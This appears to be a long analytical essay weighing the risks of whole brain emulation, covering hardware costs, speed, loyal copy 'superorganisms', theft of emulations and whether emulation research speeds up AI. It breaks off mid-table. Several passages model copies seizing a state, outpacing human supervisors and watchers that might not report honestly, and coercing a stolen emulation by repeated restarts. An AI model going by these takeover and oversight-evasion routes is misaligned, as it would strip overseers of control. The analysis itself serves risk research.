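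The 2026 memo on LessWrong gives a much smaller number. Its central estimate is that one emulation needs 20,000 H100s. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year, so a million dollars would run one emulation for 25 hours. Sandberg's measure assumes the chips are bought. At $30,000 each they would cost $600 million, so a million dollars would buy 0.0017 of an emulation.

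The memo also cites a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. If those chips did nothing else, they could run 2,000 emulations in 2026 and 5,000 in 2027. With 1% of the chips, the numbers would be 20 and 50. Forty million H100s would cost $1.2 trillion at the same price, and we can use that sum to compare the two sources.

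| Source and assumption | Emulations per $1 million of computers | Emulations on $1.2 trillion of computers |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 memo, current chips | 0.0017 | 2,000 |
| Sandberg, hardware arrives last | 0.001 to 1 | 1,200 to 1.2 million |
| Sandberg, densest half of scenarios | Under 1,000 | Under 1.2 billion |
| Sandberg, top quarter of scenarios | Several billion or more | Several quadrillion or more |

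These estimates refer to different times, so they conflict less than they seem to. The memo prices an emulation on current chips, but nobody can build one now because the scan and the functional model are missing. Computers will probably get cheaper in the meantime. The next table starts from 0.0017 emulations per million dollars in 2026 and assumes the hardware price of one emulation halves every two or every four years.

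| Year emulation arrives | Per $1 million, if the price halves every two years | Per $1 million, if it halves every four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2048, near Schons's optimistic date | 3.4 | 0.075 |
| 2064, Sandberg's median | 870 | 1.2 |
| 2125, the surveyed neuroscientists' median | 1.3 trillion | 47,000 |

The slower rate may be more accurate, because memory is the main constraint and has been getting cheaper more slowly than processing power. Nobody can sensibly project either rate to 2125. But if the functional model takes several more decades, as many forecasters expect, even slow hardware progress would allow thousands or millions of emulations soon after the first.

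A state could keep track of 2,000 emulations. Each would occupy 20,000 chips drawing about 14 megawatts, which is hard to hide, and inspectors could visit the building or cut off its power. Even at five times human speed, together they would do about as much thinking as 10,000 people. Their numbers alone would not overwhelm anyone, but they could still be dangerous if somebody put them in charge of weapons or a government.

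A billion emulations at the same speed would do as much thinking as five billion people. If the computers already existed, the population could grow from one to a billion as fast as operators could copy files and obtain machines. Governments would have little time to write laws for emulations or train inspectors, and evaluators might still be in the first month of testing the original emulation. Whoever wanted a billion copies would have to buy, rent or steal computers that other people owned and were using for other things.

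### What speed adds

An emulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and its chips must exchange signals before each new step. At *N* times human speed, each step must finish within 100/*N* microseconds. The memo estimates that the calculations alone take about 11 microseconds on 20,000 chips. At five times human speed, each step can take 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for communication. At ten times human speed, each step can take only 10 microseconds, so 20,000 chips cannot keep up.

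More chips would shorten the calculations but cost more, and signals would still need time to travel between them. At 100 times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as one round trip through the network. Sandberg expects that a large surplus might allow very fast emulations, to the extent that a brain's work can be divided among processors. Current networks don't allow the work to be divided very far, so most of a surplus would go into running more copies.

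Robin Hanson expects much higher speeds in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an economy run by emulations, which he calls "ems". He estimates that ems will usually run at about 1,000 times human speed, give or take a factor of four. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, gives the example of an em that has three years to work on a problem when a human has only a day.

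An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would be much harder to supervise than one running at five times. Someone who leaves work at six on Friday evening and returns at nine on Monday morning has been away for 63 hours. At five times human speed, an emulation would have had 315 hours, or nearly eight working weeks. Teams working in shifts could keep up with that, using good logs and a rule that the emulation pauses when no one is watching. At 1,000 times human speed, the same weekend would give it more than seven years. Only AI or other emulations could keep up, and people's control would depend on whether those watchers reported honestly.

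Speed helps an emulation most in contests that take place entirely on computers, such as breaking into a network. In *The Impact of Running People on Computers*, jefftk (2013) recalls thinking at first that speed and backups wouldn't change much, since slow thinking seldom holds back good ideas. He goes on to say that this undersells emulation, but his first thought was partly right, because a fast emulation must still wait for factories, clinical trials and other people's decisions.

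### Copies that share a goal

A large population is easier to control if its members disagree. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that copies may not disagree for long, because competition would favour groups whose members put a shared goal ahead of their own survival. He calls such a group a superorganism, after colonies of social insects.

People work less well when they are tired, bored or distracted. An operator could limit this by saving an emulation's state when she was at her best, starting a copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. He argues that a copy who cared mainly about herself would have reason to escape before she was deleted, while a member of a superorganism would accept deletion.

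Willingness to be deleted would help even more with training. An operator could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the copies who learned most, and start the next round from them. She could also experiment on the brain software, but most changes would do harm, so this would be practical only if she could delete the failed copies and reuse their computers.

Copies of one tested state would also be easy to trust. Evaluators could study that state exhaustively, and every copy would start with the same loyalties. Experience would gradually change the copies, but they could agree to be replaced by new copies of the tested state before the changes mattered. They could cooperate without courts or contracts. For example, they could avoid flooding the labour market with copies, because no member of the group would gain by secretly making more of herself.

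Shulman gives several reasons why some people might accept this life. He cites a 2009 survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts dying for her country, and do so many times over if other copies could take up their projects. Shulman concedes, though, that the survey didn't ask about copies who exist alongside one another.

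Such people need not be common, because one suitable volunteer could supply any number of copies. Owners would keep adding copies as long as each earned more than her computer cost to rent, and competition among the copies would lower wages until they just covered the rent. At that point even a small advantage would let one lineage (all the copies descended from a single original) outbid the others for hardware. Copies who insisted on living for themselves could no longer pay their rent.

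How fast this happened would depend on how fast the population turned over. If a superorganism began as 1% of all emulations, and its numbers grew 5% more than everyone else's with each round of reinvestment, it would make up half the population after about 94 rounds. Governments would have most of a century to respond if there were one round a year, but less than two years if there were one a week. Shulman takes the fast case seriously, citing estimates that an emulation economy might double in size every few weeks.

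A government could forbid superorganisms, but a country that allowed them might grow faster and then disarm the others. To illustrate the military advantage, Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. An ordinary person in the attacking country would face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its lost members as soon as it built new hardware, so it might consider the attack worthwhile.

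Copies of a single emulation might also take over a state from within. They could fill the army, the civil service and the police, with one copy to watch each of the other residents if necessary. Regularly replacing them with fresh copies from the same saved version would keep them from changing their minds. A government staffed this way could enforce a liberal constitution very reliably, or make a dictatorship permanent.

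Shulman sees benefits in this discipline too. Two countries that distrusted each other could send inspection teams drawn from both countries' lineages to look for treaty violations. They could restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state after each visit so that they took no military secrets home. Enough such agreements might produce a "singleton", a single world authority able to prevent the ruinous competition he also fears. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon likewise describes emulation as "not a stable resting point". Biological people would keep control under a singleton only if it continued to answer to them.

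All this requires a hardware surplus. At $40,000 an hour per copy, testing one teaching method on 1,000 copies for a month would cost about $29 billion. If $1 million of hardware could run one emulation, the same experiment would need $1 billion of computers, which the experimenter could reuse the next month. The kind of selection Shulman describes therefore could not begin with the memo's first emulations, but could begin within a few decades if computers kept getting cheaper.

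### Hanson's competing clans

According to Reason, Hanson's *The Age of Em* also predicts that nearly all emulations would be copies of perhaps a few hundred people, and at most about a thousand, chosen mostly for their productivity. Each person's copies would form a clan with billions or even trillions of members. But the clans would compete, and their members would still be individuals who traded and sometimes quarrelled with each other.

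Hanson replied to Shulman in the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts that shared values help people cooperate, though even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly. He thinks shared values take a lot of effort to maintain, and more as a group grows. The parts of one brain share more values than the members of a species do, and a firm or a team shares more than a nation. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values tend to drift apart, and it takes effort to find the differences and remove them.

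He also thinks short-lived copies would be poor at innovation. If one copy became a surgeon and another an accountant, there might be no way to merge what they had learned into a single mind. A clan that kept returning to one saved state would have to choose a generalist who was worse than a specialist at each job. Evolution and culture have already shaped people to be loyal to their teams, so making them much more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

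Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains that Shulman describes. Before being copied, an emulation could agree on what resources her copy would start with, and that the copy's life would end when she could no longer pay for it. A clan would need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from stealing or enslaving its members, and applying the same rights within the clan would cost little more.

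A commenter on the post adds that the copies' shared values must also be of the right kind. A million copies who all believed that the individual comes first would make a poor superorganism, and copies of many ordinary people would probably believe this.

Hanson's reply is persuasive against the idea that one superorganism would naturally come to rule the world, but it is less reassuring about a coup in a single country. Armies and police forces need many people with the same training, and Hanson grants that copies of one intensively trained worker would agree on values more easily. They also wouldn't have to stay in agreement for long, because a coup can succeed in days, whereas the values of copies that an economy relied on would have years to drift.

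Hanson's alternative, a market of clans, could also end human control. The clans could gradually take over economic and political life even if they all obeyed the law and honoured their contracts. Shulman's superorganism would at least have leaders with whom humans could bargain, but nobody would be in charge of Hanson's market.

Both pictures depend on who chooses which people to copy. A critic writing for Econlib (2016) asks why employers would not just copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. A follow-up from Econlib (2016) adds that humans would at first control both which brains to copy and the conditions in which the copies woke up. Most people would not regard the copies as human, so the law would not protect them, and a large majority would probably be slaves in practice.

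If the critic is right, operators would keep control of their emulations for longer than Hanson expects, and the main danger would be what the operators did with so many obedient workers. The argument seems strongest for routine jobs. A company that needed someone to negotiate, invent or command would have reason to copy a more independent person, whose copies would be harder to control.

### Fighting over the technology

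Human governments might also go to war over emulation before there were enough emulations to threaten anyone. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that the danger depends largely on the order in which researchers solve the technical problems. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because processors would then be slower, which would make its effects more gradual.

Their argument depends on how much surplus hardware exists when emulation first succeeds. If a country's first emulations were few and cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year each, they would give it little advantage, and other countries would have time to catch up or negotiate. But if the first success could produce a billion workers within months, rivals might never catch up. A government that expected a rival to do this would have a reason to attack beforehand.

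Suppose a country's leaders estimated that falling behind in brain emulation would be ten times as bad as fighting a preventive war. Considering only these two outcomes, they would prefer war if they thought the chance of falling behind without one was above 10%. Their decision would depend on what they believed about the technology, even if those beliefs were wrong. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) discusses a RAND paper on the same problem in the race for advanced AI. His answer to whether the race makes war more likely is "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He describes a trap for government advisers, since explaining how much the technology could change might itself raise the risk of war.

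By the estimates above, the price of a whole emulation would fall to a million dollars in about 2045 if hardware prices halved every two years, or about 2063 if they halved every four. An emulation that worked before then would still be expensive, so it would probably spread gradually, as Eckersley and Sandberg want. There is therefore limited time to act on the idea that "sooner is safer", and most forecasts put human emulation near the end of that period or after it.

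Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. In Sandberg's model, when scanning is the last technology to arrive, a few brains may become the templates for a great many emulations. If thousands of scans were already in storage when the functional model began to work, the first emulations could be thousands of different people, and it would be harder for one person's copies to dominate. But scans made too early might miss something the model turned out to need, and every stored scan would be a person someone could steal.

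Emulations could make good targets. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that the inhabitants of *The Age of Em* might all live in a few giant cities, where a few big bombs could destroy the entire population. The same would be true of 2,000 emulations in a handful of data centres. If operators kept backups elsewhere, a bomb would not have to kill anyone permanently, but emulations would also be more willing to risk a war, as in Shulman's example.

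### Stolen people and stolen computers

A thief could steal a copy of an emulation, or the computing time to run one. At present prices, stealing the computing time is much harder to get away with.

In the memo's central case, an emulation's data take up about two petabytes. Sending them over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 44 hours at full speed, and an alert operator should notice the transfer. The data would also fit on 100 large hard drives, which an employee with a van could move. A thief would need 20,000 chips to run the copy in real time, so at first only states and very large companies could make much use of it.

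However, a stolen copy doesn't expire. If the price of the hardware halved every two years, $600 million worth of chips would cost about $1 million after 18 or 19 years. The thief could wait, or pass the file to someone else, and no court could be sure it had recovered every copy.

A thief who stole an emulation could turn her against her employer even if she were a decent person. Suppose each conversation had only a 1% chance of persuading or frightening her into cooperating. After each failure, the thief could restart her from the same saved state, with no memory of the attempt. In 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If each attempt took an hour, all 300 would cost $12 million in total. Ordinary people stay loyal partly because anyone trying to corrupt them gets only a few chances.

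People who hope to be emulated see a risk to themselves. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, mentions the fear that someone with bad intentions might control the operating system a mind runs on. It adds that this is more frightening for those who think the emulation would really be them.

Stealing the computing time would be difficult as long as an emulation needed thousands of closely connected chips. Hijacked home computers would be nearly useless. Signals take roughly a tenth of a second to cross the world and return, but the emulation's chips must exchange signals for every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. An emulation spread across the internet would therefore run at about a thousandth of human speed and take almost three years to live through one day. A thief would need a data centre,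 and its owner would soon notice that someone else was using 20,000 chips.

If an emulation could run on about $1,000 worth of hardware, nearly every office would contain a machine that could run one. Computing power would be easier to steal, because there would be more machines to take over and thefts would be harder to notice. In this scenario, Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to destabilise world politics.

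Theft of computing power would also undermine Hanson's clans. His contracts work because a copy who cannot pay for hardware stops running. A copy who could take over someone else's machine could keep running and make more copies without paying. Clans that stole would then outgrow clans that paid, and competition would reward skill at breaking into computers more than any useful work.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* includes a scenario titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to a science-fiction forum thread about the paper (*Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*). A participant in the thread argues that matters could be worse if other AI arrives before emulation, since a highly capable AI could probably hack or enslave an emulated person easily. The forum is a weak source, but the point is reasonable, and it applies to most current forecasts, in which general AI comes first.

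### Whether the technology should be open

If thieves can't be kept out, it matters who knows how to build and run an emulation. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that publishing the technology would make it safer if operators can secure their computers, but might make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They tentatively think security is achievable, so they favour open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

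When computers are secure, the main danger is that one government or company will get the technology long before anyone else. Publishing the emulation software shortens that lead, which gives rivals less reason to attack. It also lets outsiders check the software for hidden ways to edit or command the people it runs. If computers are insecure, however, publication puts emulations that can be stolen in the hands of more operators and gives thieves the software to run them.

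The risk of theft rises quickly with the number of operators. Suppose each operator has a 1% chance per year of having a copy stolen. With one operator, the chance of at least one theft in ten years is about 10%. With 50 operators, it is over 99%. For 50 operators to be as safe as one, each would have to cut its yearly risk to about 0.02%. Open software might be more secure because more people look for its flaws, but that alone probably wouldn't cut the risk fiftyfold.

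Since the paper appeared in 2014, AI systems have become able to do much of the work of breaking into a network with little human help. Defenders can use the same systems to find and repair flaws in their own software. An attacker needs only one flaw and can use it at once, while a defender must write a repair, test it and install it on every machine. But defenders can examine private code before anyone else sees it, and can keep searching until the AI finds nothing more. It isn't yet clear which side will gain more in the end.

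The first emulations would be unusually easy to defend. Their operator would run one known program on dedicated machines in a guarded building, with few connections to the outside. If each emulation cost $350 million a year to run, another $35 million for security would add only 10%. Very few ordinary computers are protected this well. If emulations later became cheap enough to run in offices and homes, their safety would depend on owners remembering to install security updates. The condition for openness might therefore be met when emulation arrived but no longer be met 20 years later.

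Evidence from today's AI also has limited value because general AI may arrive before emulation, which would give both attackers and defenders much better tools than anyone has tested. Better software would not remove the human risks, because an employee who was bribed or threatened, or who felt sorry for an emulation, could carry a copy out of even the best-defended building.

Developers could publish the scanning methods and emulation software while keeping each person's scan secure. This would bring most of the benefits of openness without giving anyone else a scan to run. It would still be risky if attackers turned out to have the advantage, because a stolen scan would be immediately usable. Developers can't undo publication, which favours waiting for better evidence about security. But the longer one developer keeps the technology secret, the more reason its rivals have to fear that it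 is getting ahead.

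## Whether pursuing emulation would lower or raise the risk from AI

Emulation research could change the risk from AI long before anyone runs a human emulation, and even if nobody ever does. Scientists who study brains closely enough to copy them will learn things that AI developers can use. If a human emulation did arrive before de novo AI, people would still have to deal with de novo AI afterwards, though supporters of emulation think emulated people would make this easier.

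### What AI developers could take from unfinished work

Neuromorphic AI borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any particular brain. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that a push for emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead, because both draw on the same neuroscience. He called such links technology couplings. Funding emulation research could therefore do harm even if an emulation would be safer than ordinary AI. The first powerful result of that research might be a system that had some of the brain's ability to learn but no human values, and that its makers only partly understood.

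The Effective Altruism Forum essay that calls emulation research net harmful turns this worry into a general argument. It has five premises:

1. Researchers will produce partial emulations before they can produce a whole one.
2. Some partial emulations will have abilities that the AI systems of the time lack.
3. AI developers will get hold of those abilities and build on them.
4. The resulting AI will not have human values, and its early arrival will make a catastrophe more likely.
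5. An emulation project is much more likely to stall partway than to finish.

By the essay's rough estimate, solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would do harm, and only solving nearly all of them would help.

Partial emulations would almost certainly come first. The essay counts even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron as one. To avoid them, a project would need something like a scanner that produced no useful data until the last stage of its development and then produced it all at once. Real plans start with worms, flies and mice. One commenter defends that sequence as a safe way to learn what a model needs, since an emulated mouse would almost certainly not become superintelligent, however long it ran. The essay's author replies that the danger would come from other people, who could take the emulated mouse's cortex, enlarge it many times and train it. If the forecasts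 for mouse and human emulation are right, they would have one to six decades to do so before anyone had a human emulation.

Even if a project tried to copy a brain without learning how it works, a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, which AI developers could then train. Leaving out the update rules would make the work less useful to them, but the result would be a frozen emulation, which, according to the essay, is about as useful as a modern language model. Secrecy would also be difficult, because the project would need many specialists for many years and some would change jobs. Merely knowing that a method works also helps others repeat it.

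It is much less clear whether partial emulations would offer AI developers anything new. The same commenter points out that AI companies already improve their systems quickly without help from brain research. The essay's author replies that plans for an emulation to protect humanity from AI assume it could do something the AI of the time could not, such as rapidly making itself more intelligent. Without such an ability, the emulation would offer little protection. But a project that succeeded in building an emulation with that ability would have put the ability into a computer some time before the project finished, and others could take it.

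This dilemma leaves out the possibility that an emulation might be valuable because it is trustworthy rather than because it can outthink AI. Developers could not get that trustworthiness from a partial emulation that lacked it. However, a trustworthy emulation that was weaker than other AI could only advise and supervise, and could not win a conflict.

### Byrnes's case for mapping brains

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains produce motives, argued in 2023 that connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, looks very good for reducing the danger from AI. He defends only the mapping, and agrees with the essay about projects that aim at a true human emulation.

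He thinks a connectome would reveal little that AI developers want. Scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. The cortex learns in much the same way throughout, so a small sample shows nearly everything that a map of the whole brain would. A connectome is also a snapshot. It may record what an animal has learned, but developers already have language models that are very good at applying existing knowledge. Understanding how a brain works out something new would help them more.

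A map would be more useful for understanding innate drives, because scientists have to study the small groups of neurons behind them one at a time, and a map would help them decide which to study first. It wouldn't by itself show which cells are responsible for compassion. Engineers who understood those drives might be able to build an AI with similar ones. The knowledge should speed up developers very little, because they can make AI more capable without it.

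Byrnes also doubts that anyone could get powerful AI from a copy they didn't understand. He gives the example of the 1972 video game *Pong*. By his account, even the fastest modern computer could not run the game in real time by simulating its individual transistors, but a programmer who understands its logic can reproduce it easily.

The essay's author gives connectomics a little credit but thinks that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build. He also distrusts the general form of the argument. People have often funded AI safety research that they expected to speed AI up slightly and make it much safer, and in his view it mostly just sped AI up. Byrnes replies that past mistakes are a reason to examine each proposal closely, not to reject them all. The author doubts that funders can tell good proposals from bad ones even when they look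 closely.

Byrnes's distinction gives a reason to treat mapping the brain's wiring more leniently than research into update rules. The rules are closer to what AI developers want, but they are also what emulation most lacks, so no project could complete an emulation without them. His hopes for connectomics also depend on timing. He imagines a basic human connectome in about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short, and many forecasts put general AI before then. A mouse connectome would come sooner, but researchers would still need years to make sense of it.

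### How far emulation funding would speed up AI

The essay doesn't estimate how much emulation research would speed up AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that investing $100 million in this research would speed up AI by about a day.

The estimate assumes that neuroscience is responsible for some share *c* of progress in AI, and that emulation research contributes in proportion to its cost. If *I* is the investment and *S* is yearly spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, then

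acceleration in years = *c* × *I* ÷ *S*.

With *c* at 3%, *I* at $100 million and *S* at $1.5 billion, the acceleration is 0.002 years, or a little under a day. The date of general AI doesn't affect this result, because a later date makes $100 million a smaller share of the neuroscience done by then but also gives neuroscience more time to contribute.

The 3% figure is based partly on history. The memo's appendix sorts 20 advances in machine learning by how much they owed to neuroscience. Two owed it a great deal: the neural network, and a design for recognising images that imitates the visual system. Five had a weak connection. The other 13 had none, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The appendix puts neuroscience's share at 20% over the whole history, on a generous count, and near zero over the last five years.

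An average like this might miss a rare breakthrough. If there were a 20% chance each decade that a neuroscience discovery would bring AI forward by five years, the expected gain would be one year per decade, which would raise *c* to 10%. The memo's full range, which includes this case, is 0.2 to 4 days. An AI model helped produce the appendix. The estimates are rough, and most of the inputs are guesses.

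The result still contradicts the essay less than it seems to. The essay is about projects that get most of the way to a human emulation, and those would cost far more than $100 million. If the formula held at $50 billion, which is within Schons's expected range for a human emulation, the acceleration would be about a year with *c* at 3% and more than three years with *c* at 10%. So a serious attempt to complete a human emulation might do a lot of this kind of harm, even though a small grant would do almost none.

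Spending in proportion to neuroscience as a whole may also be the wrong measure, because emulation research deliberately seeks the mechanisms that make brains intelligent. According to the essay, neuroscience has had little influence so far because it hasn't got very far. If so, the historical share is weak evidence of what would happen once researchers could emulate a working mouse.

### A company that wants the algorithms

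At least one company is already looking for brain mechanisms to use in AI. The startup Flourish raised $500 million in a round backed by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, according to *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026). *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (bb.lv, 2026), a Russian-language summary of a WIRED article, reports that Bezos contributed $100 million, that the company was valued at $2.5 billion, and that Lux Capital and Google Ventures were among the other large investors.

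Flourish wants to build a "synthetic AI brain" that uses 50 watts or less and keeps learning after its training ends, rather than copy a person. Its founders are Thomas Reardon, who previously led Meta's work on connecting computers to the nervous system, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon vice-president. According to bb.lv, the company admits it has no results to show yet.

Flourish's methods overlap with those of emulation research. РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, which also draws on WIRED's reporting, reports that Flourish is buying electron microscopes and studying cortical columns, small units of tissue that repeat across the cortex. Flourish expects a full equivalent of the human brain to take seven to ten years. Before then, it hopes to sell a memory system modelled on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps to form memories, so that AI can learn while people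 are using it. The article also cites a finding that a fruit fly's network is ten times as efficient as the transformer, but the comparison is not very informative because the article doesn't give the task or the measure.

The company's existence supports the premise that AI developers would use what emulation researchers learned. Its $500 million is more than the whole emulation field would spend in ten years at the current rate. But investors can be wrong, and it is still unproven that brain mechanisms would improve AI.

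Flourish also weakens the case against emulation research, because if a well-funded company is going to find the brain's learning methods anyway, an emulation project adds less danger by finding them too. The essay accepts that if Flourish or a similar group had already found these methods but not yet turned them into dangerous AI, racing to finish a human emulation might be worthwhile. It still argues that a determined emulation project could add to the harm today, because it might succeed where others wouldn't try.

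### Two dangerous transitions

Developing emulation before superintelligent AI could expose humanity to two very dangerous transitions instead of one. Even if emulation turned out well, people would still face the arrival of superintelligent AI, unless they could agree never to build it. They might not have long to prepare, because emulated researchers could also work on making AI more capable. If superintelligent AI came first and turned out well, it could help people manage emulation later.

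The two arguments fit into one formula. Let *n* be the probability that a push for emulation leads to neuromorphic AI first, and *w* the probability that it leads to a whole human emulation first. In all other cases, ordinary AI arrives first, as it would have done without the push. The total risk of catastrophe is then

*R* = *n* *N* + *w* [*E* + (1 − *E*) *L*] + (1 − *n* − *w*) *A*,

where *N* is the risk from neuromorphic AI, *E* the risk from emulation itself, *L* the risk from later AI if the world has got through emulation safely, and *A* the risk from ordinary AI that arrives first. For simplicity, the formula assumes that without the push the risk would be just *A*.

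The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Quantity | Favourable to emulation | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| *n*, chance of neuromorphic AI first | 5% | 15% |
| *w*, chance of emulation first | 20% | 3% |
| *N*, risk from neuromorphic AI | 35% | 40% |
| *E*, risk from emulation | 5% | 15% |
| *L*, risk from later AI | 10% | 20% |
| *A*, risk from ordinary AI | 30% | 30% |
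| **Total risk with the push** | **27.2%** | **31.6%** |
| **Total risk without it** | **30%** | **30%** |

In the favourable column, nearly all the benefit comes from the 20% chance that emulation arrives first and makes later AI much safer. Neuromorphic AI accounts for nearly all the harm in the unfavourable column. Emulation arriving first adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the risk there, because it has only a 3% chance of happening and the combined risk from emulation and later AI is 32%, compared with 30% from ordinary AI. Even if *E* and *L* took their values from the favourable column, the push would still raise the risk in the unfavourable column by about one percentage point.

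The balance between *n* and *w* therefore matters more than how safe an emulation would be. The earlier calculation gave emulation a 2.7% to 20% chance of arriving before general AI, and those figures are probably upper bounds. A supporter of emulation who accepts the low end has to believe either that the research is also very unlikely to produce neuromorphic AI, or that neuromorphic AI would be no worse than ordinary AI. The second belief has some basis, since ordinary AI is not guaranteed to have human values either, and if Byrnes is right, engineers might learn from brain research how to build something like compassion. But neuromorphic AI would probably arrive sooner than developers expected, and methods for testing language models might not work on it.

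Setting neuromorphic AI aside, coming first is an improvement only if

*E* < (*A* − *L*) ÷ (1 − *L*).

If emulation cut the later AI risk from 30% to 20%, its own risk would have to be below 12.5% for the total risk to fall. If the AI risk without emulation were only 5%, emulation's own risk would have to be below 5% even if it eliminated the later risk. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence*. He thought AI would probably be safer if emulation came first, but that the combined risk of two transitions made the overall comparison very unclear. He thought only someone quite pessimistic about how well people would handle AI should prefer to have emulation first.

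The formula leaves the reduction from *A* to *L* unexplained, and it has to come from something emulated people do.

### Copies of trusted researchers

The 2026 memo lists four things that might make an emulation useful in ways other AI is not: it is a specific person with that person's expertise, it has human values, its abilities have known limits, and the public might trust it more. The memo dismisses the last two because engineers can limit an artificial system more easily than they can rely on the limits of a copied brain, and because living people with good AI tools could earn the public's trust far more cheaply.

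The most common proposal is to scan a few trusted safety researchers and run many fast copies of them while AI is becoming dangerous. The memo argues that the copies would probably arrive too late, since emulation is likely to come after general AI. It also estimates that an hour of a copy's thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

Those prices limit what the copies could do. At the end of 2027, 1% of the world's AI chips could in theory run 50 copies, which might do the work of 1,000 people and would cost $17.5 billion a year. Employing 1,000 professionals at $200 an hour would cost about $400 million a year. The 20,000 chips that a single copy needs could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 instances of a leading AI model.

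A defender can reply that $17.5 billion a year would be a low price for copies of the best researcher in a field if they could prevent a catastrophe. Nobody can hire 1,000 people with her judgement, and the AI instances are the very systems that people don't trust. But the copies would help most in a fairly narrow range of situations. They would hardly be needed if living experts with good tools could check the AI's work, and if the AI were far beyond human understanding, people thinking five times as fast would probably not understand it either.

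The scan would also kill the researcher, at least temporarily. Good safety researchers are scarce, and the world would lose one of the best before anyone knew whether the copy worked.

A commenter on the essay suggests replacing long-lived copies with snapshots that behave like a person for a short time, perhaps 30 seconds. Researchers would arrange these snapshots in a hierarchy, where each would answer a small part of a question, pass other parts on, and then stop. No copy would last long enough for slow drift to become a problem. The essay's author asks how a 30-second human would improve on a modern AI, which can also work for much longer. At five times human speed, each 30-second answer would cost about $67, so a problem that needed a million of them would cost $67 million. The scheme would be worth that only if people had a strong reason to prefer human judgement in each small step,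 and it would still have to combine the answers correctly.

### A superintelligent emulation, or a specimen

The more ambitious proposal is to enhance a trustworthy emulation until it is superintelligent. The essay's author opposes the research but thinks this may be worth the risk, because the emulated person might then stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* objects that developers would have to stop improving de novo AI and wait for the emulation, even though AI would be cheaper, more capable and easier to improve. Evolution built the brain out of slow cells, under tight physical limits, and much of the brain does things that abstract thinking doesn't need. The memo cites a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match what a brain does. An efficient emulation needs at least 300 times as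 much. A rival AI without this burden could improve much faster.

An enhanced emulation could remove the burden by replacing parts of itself with simpler programs. Each replacement would make it more competitive but less like the person whose values justified the project. So even if every edit were safe, competition would favour the emulations that had changed most. Supporters therefore need a way to hold rivals back, which is why the memo calls the plan unlikely without a worldwide moratorium on more powerful AI.

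A third proposal is to study an emulation as a working example of human values. Researchers could use what they learned to build other AI, and the emulation itself wouldn't have to compete. One emulation might be enough, but if people's values differ a great deal, researchers would have to scan more people, and scanning would kill each of them.

The memo argues that there are easier ways to learn the same things. Language models have already learned a great deal about human values and moral reasoning from human writing. Researchers can also interview living people and run experiments with them. Some supporters hope that emulations could show what humanity would want after thinking carefully for a very long time, but such prolonged thought is the hardest behaviour to emulate, speed up and check.

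This is a good objection to using emulation to learn what people value. It is weaker if the hard part is making an AI care about those things, because a model can describe kindness accurately without being kind. An emulation might show researchers how a brain turns the idea of another person's pain into a wish to help. But according to the memo, scientists studying the brain's reward circuits would learn this long before anyone finished an emulation.

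That reply has the same structure as the essay's main argument. If unfinished research can produce useful knowledge about values, it may also produce useful knowledge about intelligence. Byrnes prefers mapping innate drives, which is an attempt to learn about values without learning about intelligence. The specimen proposal is therefore a better argument for his kind of neuroscience than for completing a human emulation.

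### When a moratorium collapses just too soon

All three proposals work best if governments impose a moratorium on AI development after general AI exists but before it becomes superintelligent. According to the memo, spending money now to speed up emulation would then matter only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulation was ready. If the moratorium lasted, emulation would arrive eventually even without the money. If it collapsed almost at once, emulation would be too late even with the money.

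Let *T* be the number of months that building an emulation would take, Δ the number of months that earlier spending saves, and *h* the chance per month that the moratorium collapses. The probability that the saved time makes the difference is approximately

*V* ≈ *h* Δ e^(−*hT*).

Here e^(−*hT*) is the chance that the moratorium survives for *T* months, and *h*Δ is the chance that it collapses during the short period saved. The memo sets *T* at 12 months and estimates that $100 million would save about 0.3 months, or nine days.

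| Average life of the moratorium | *h*, per month | Chance that nine days make the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33% | 0.2% |
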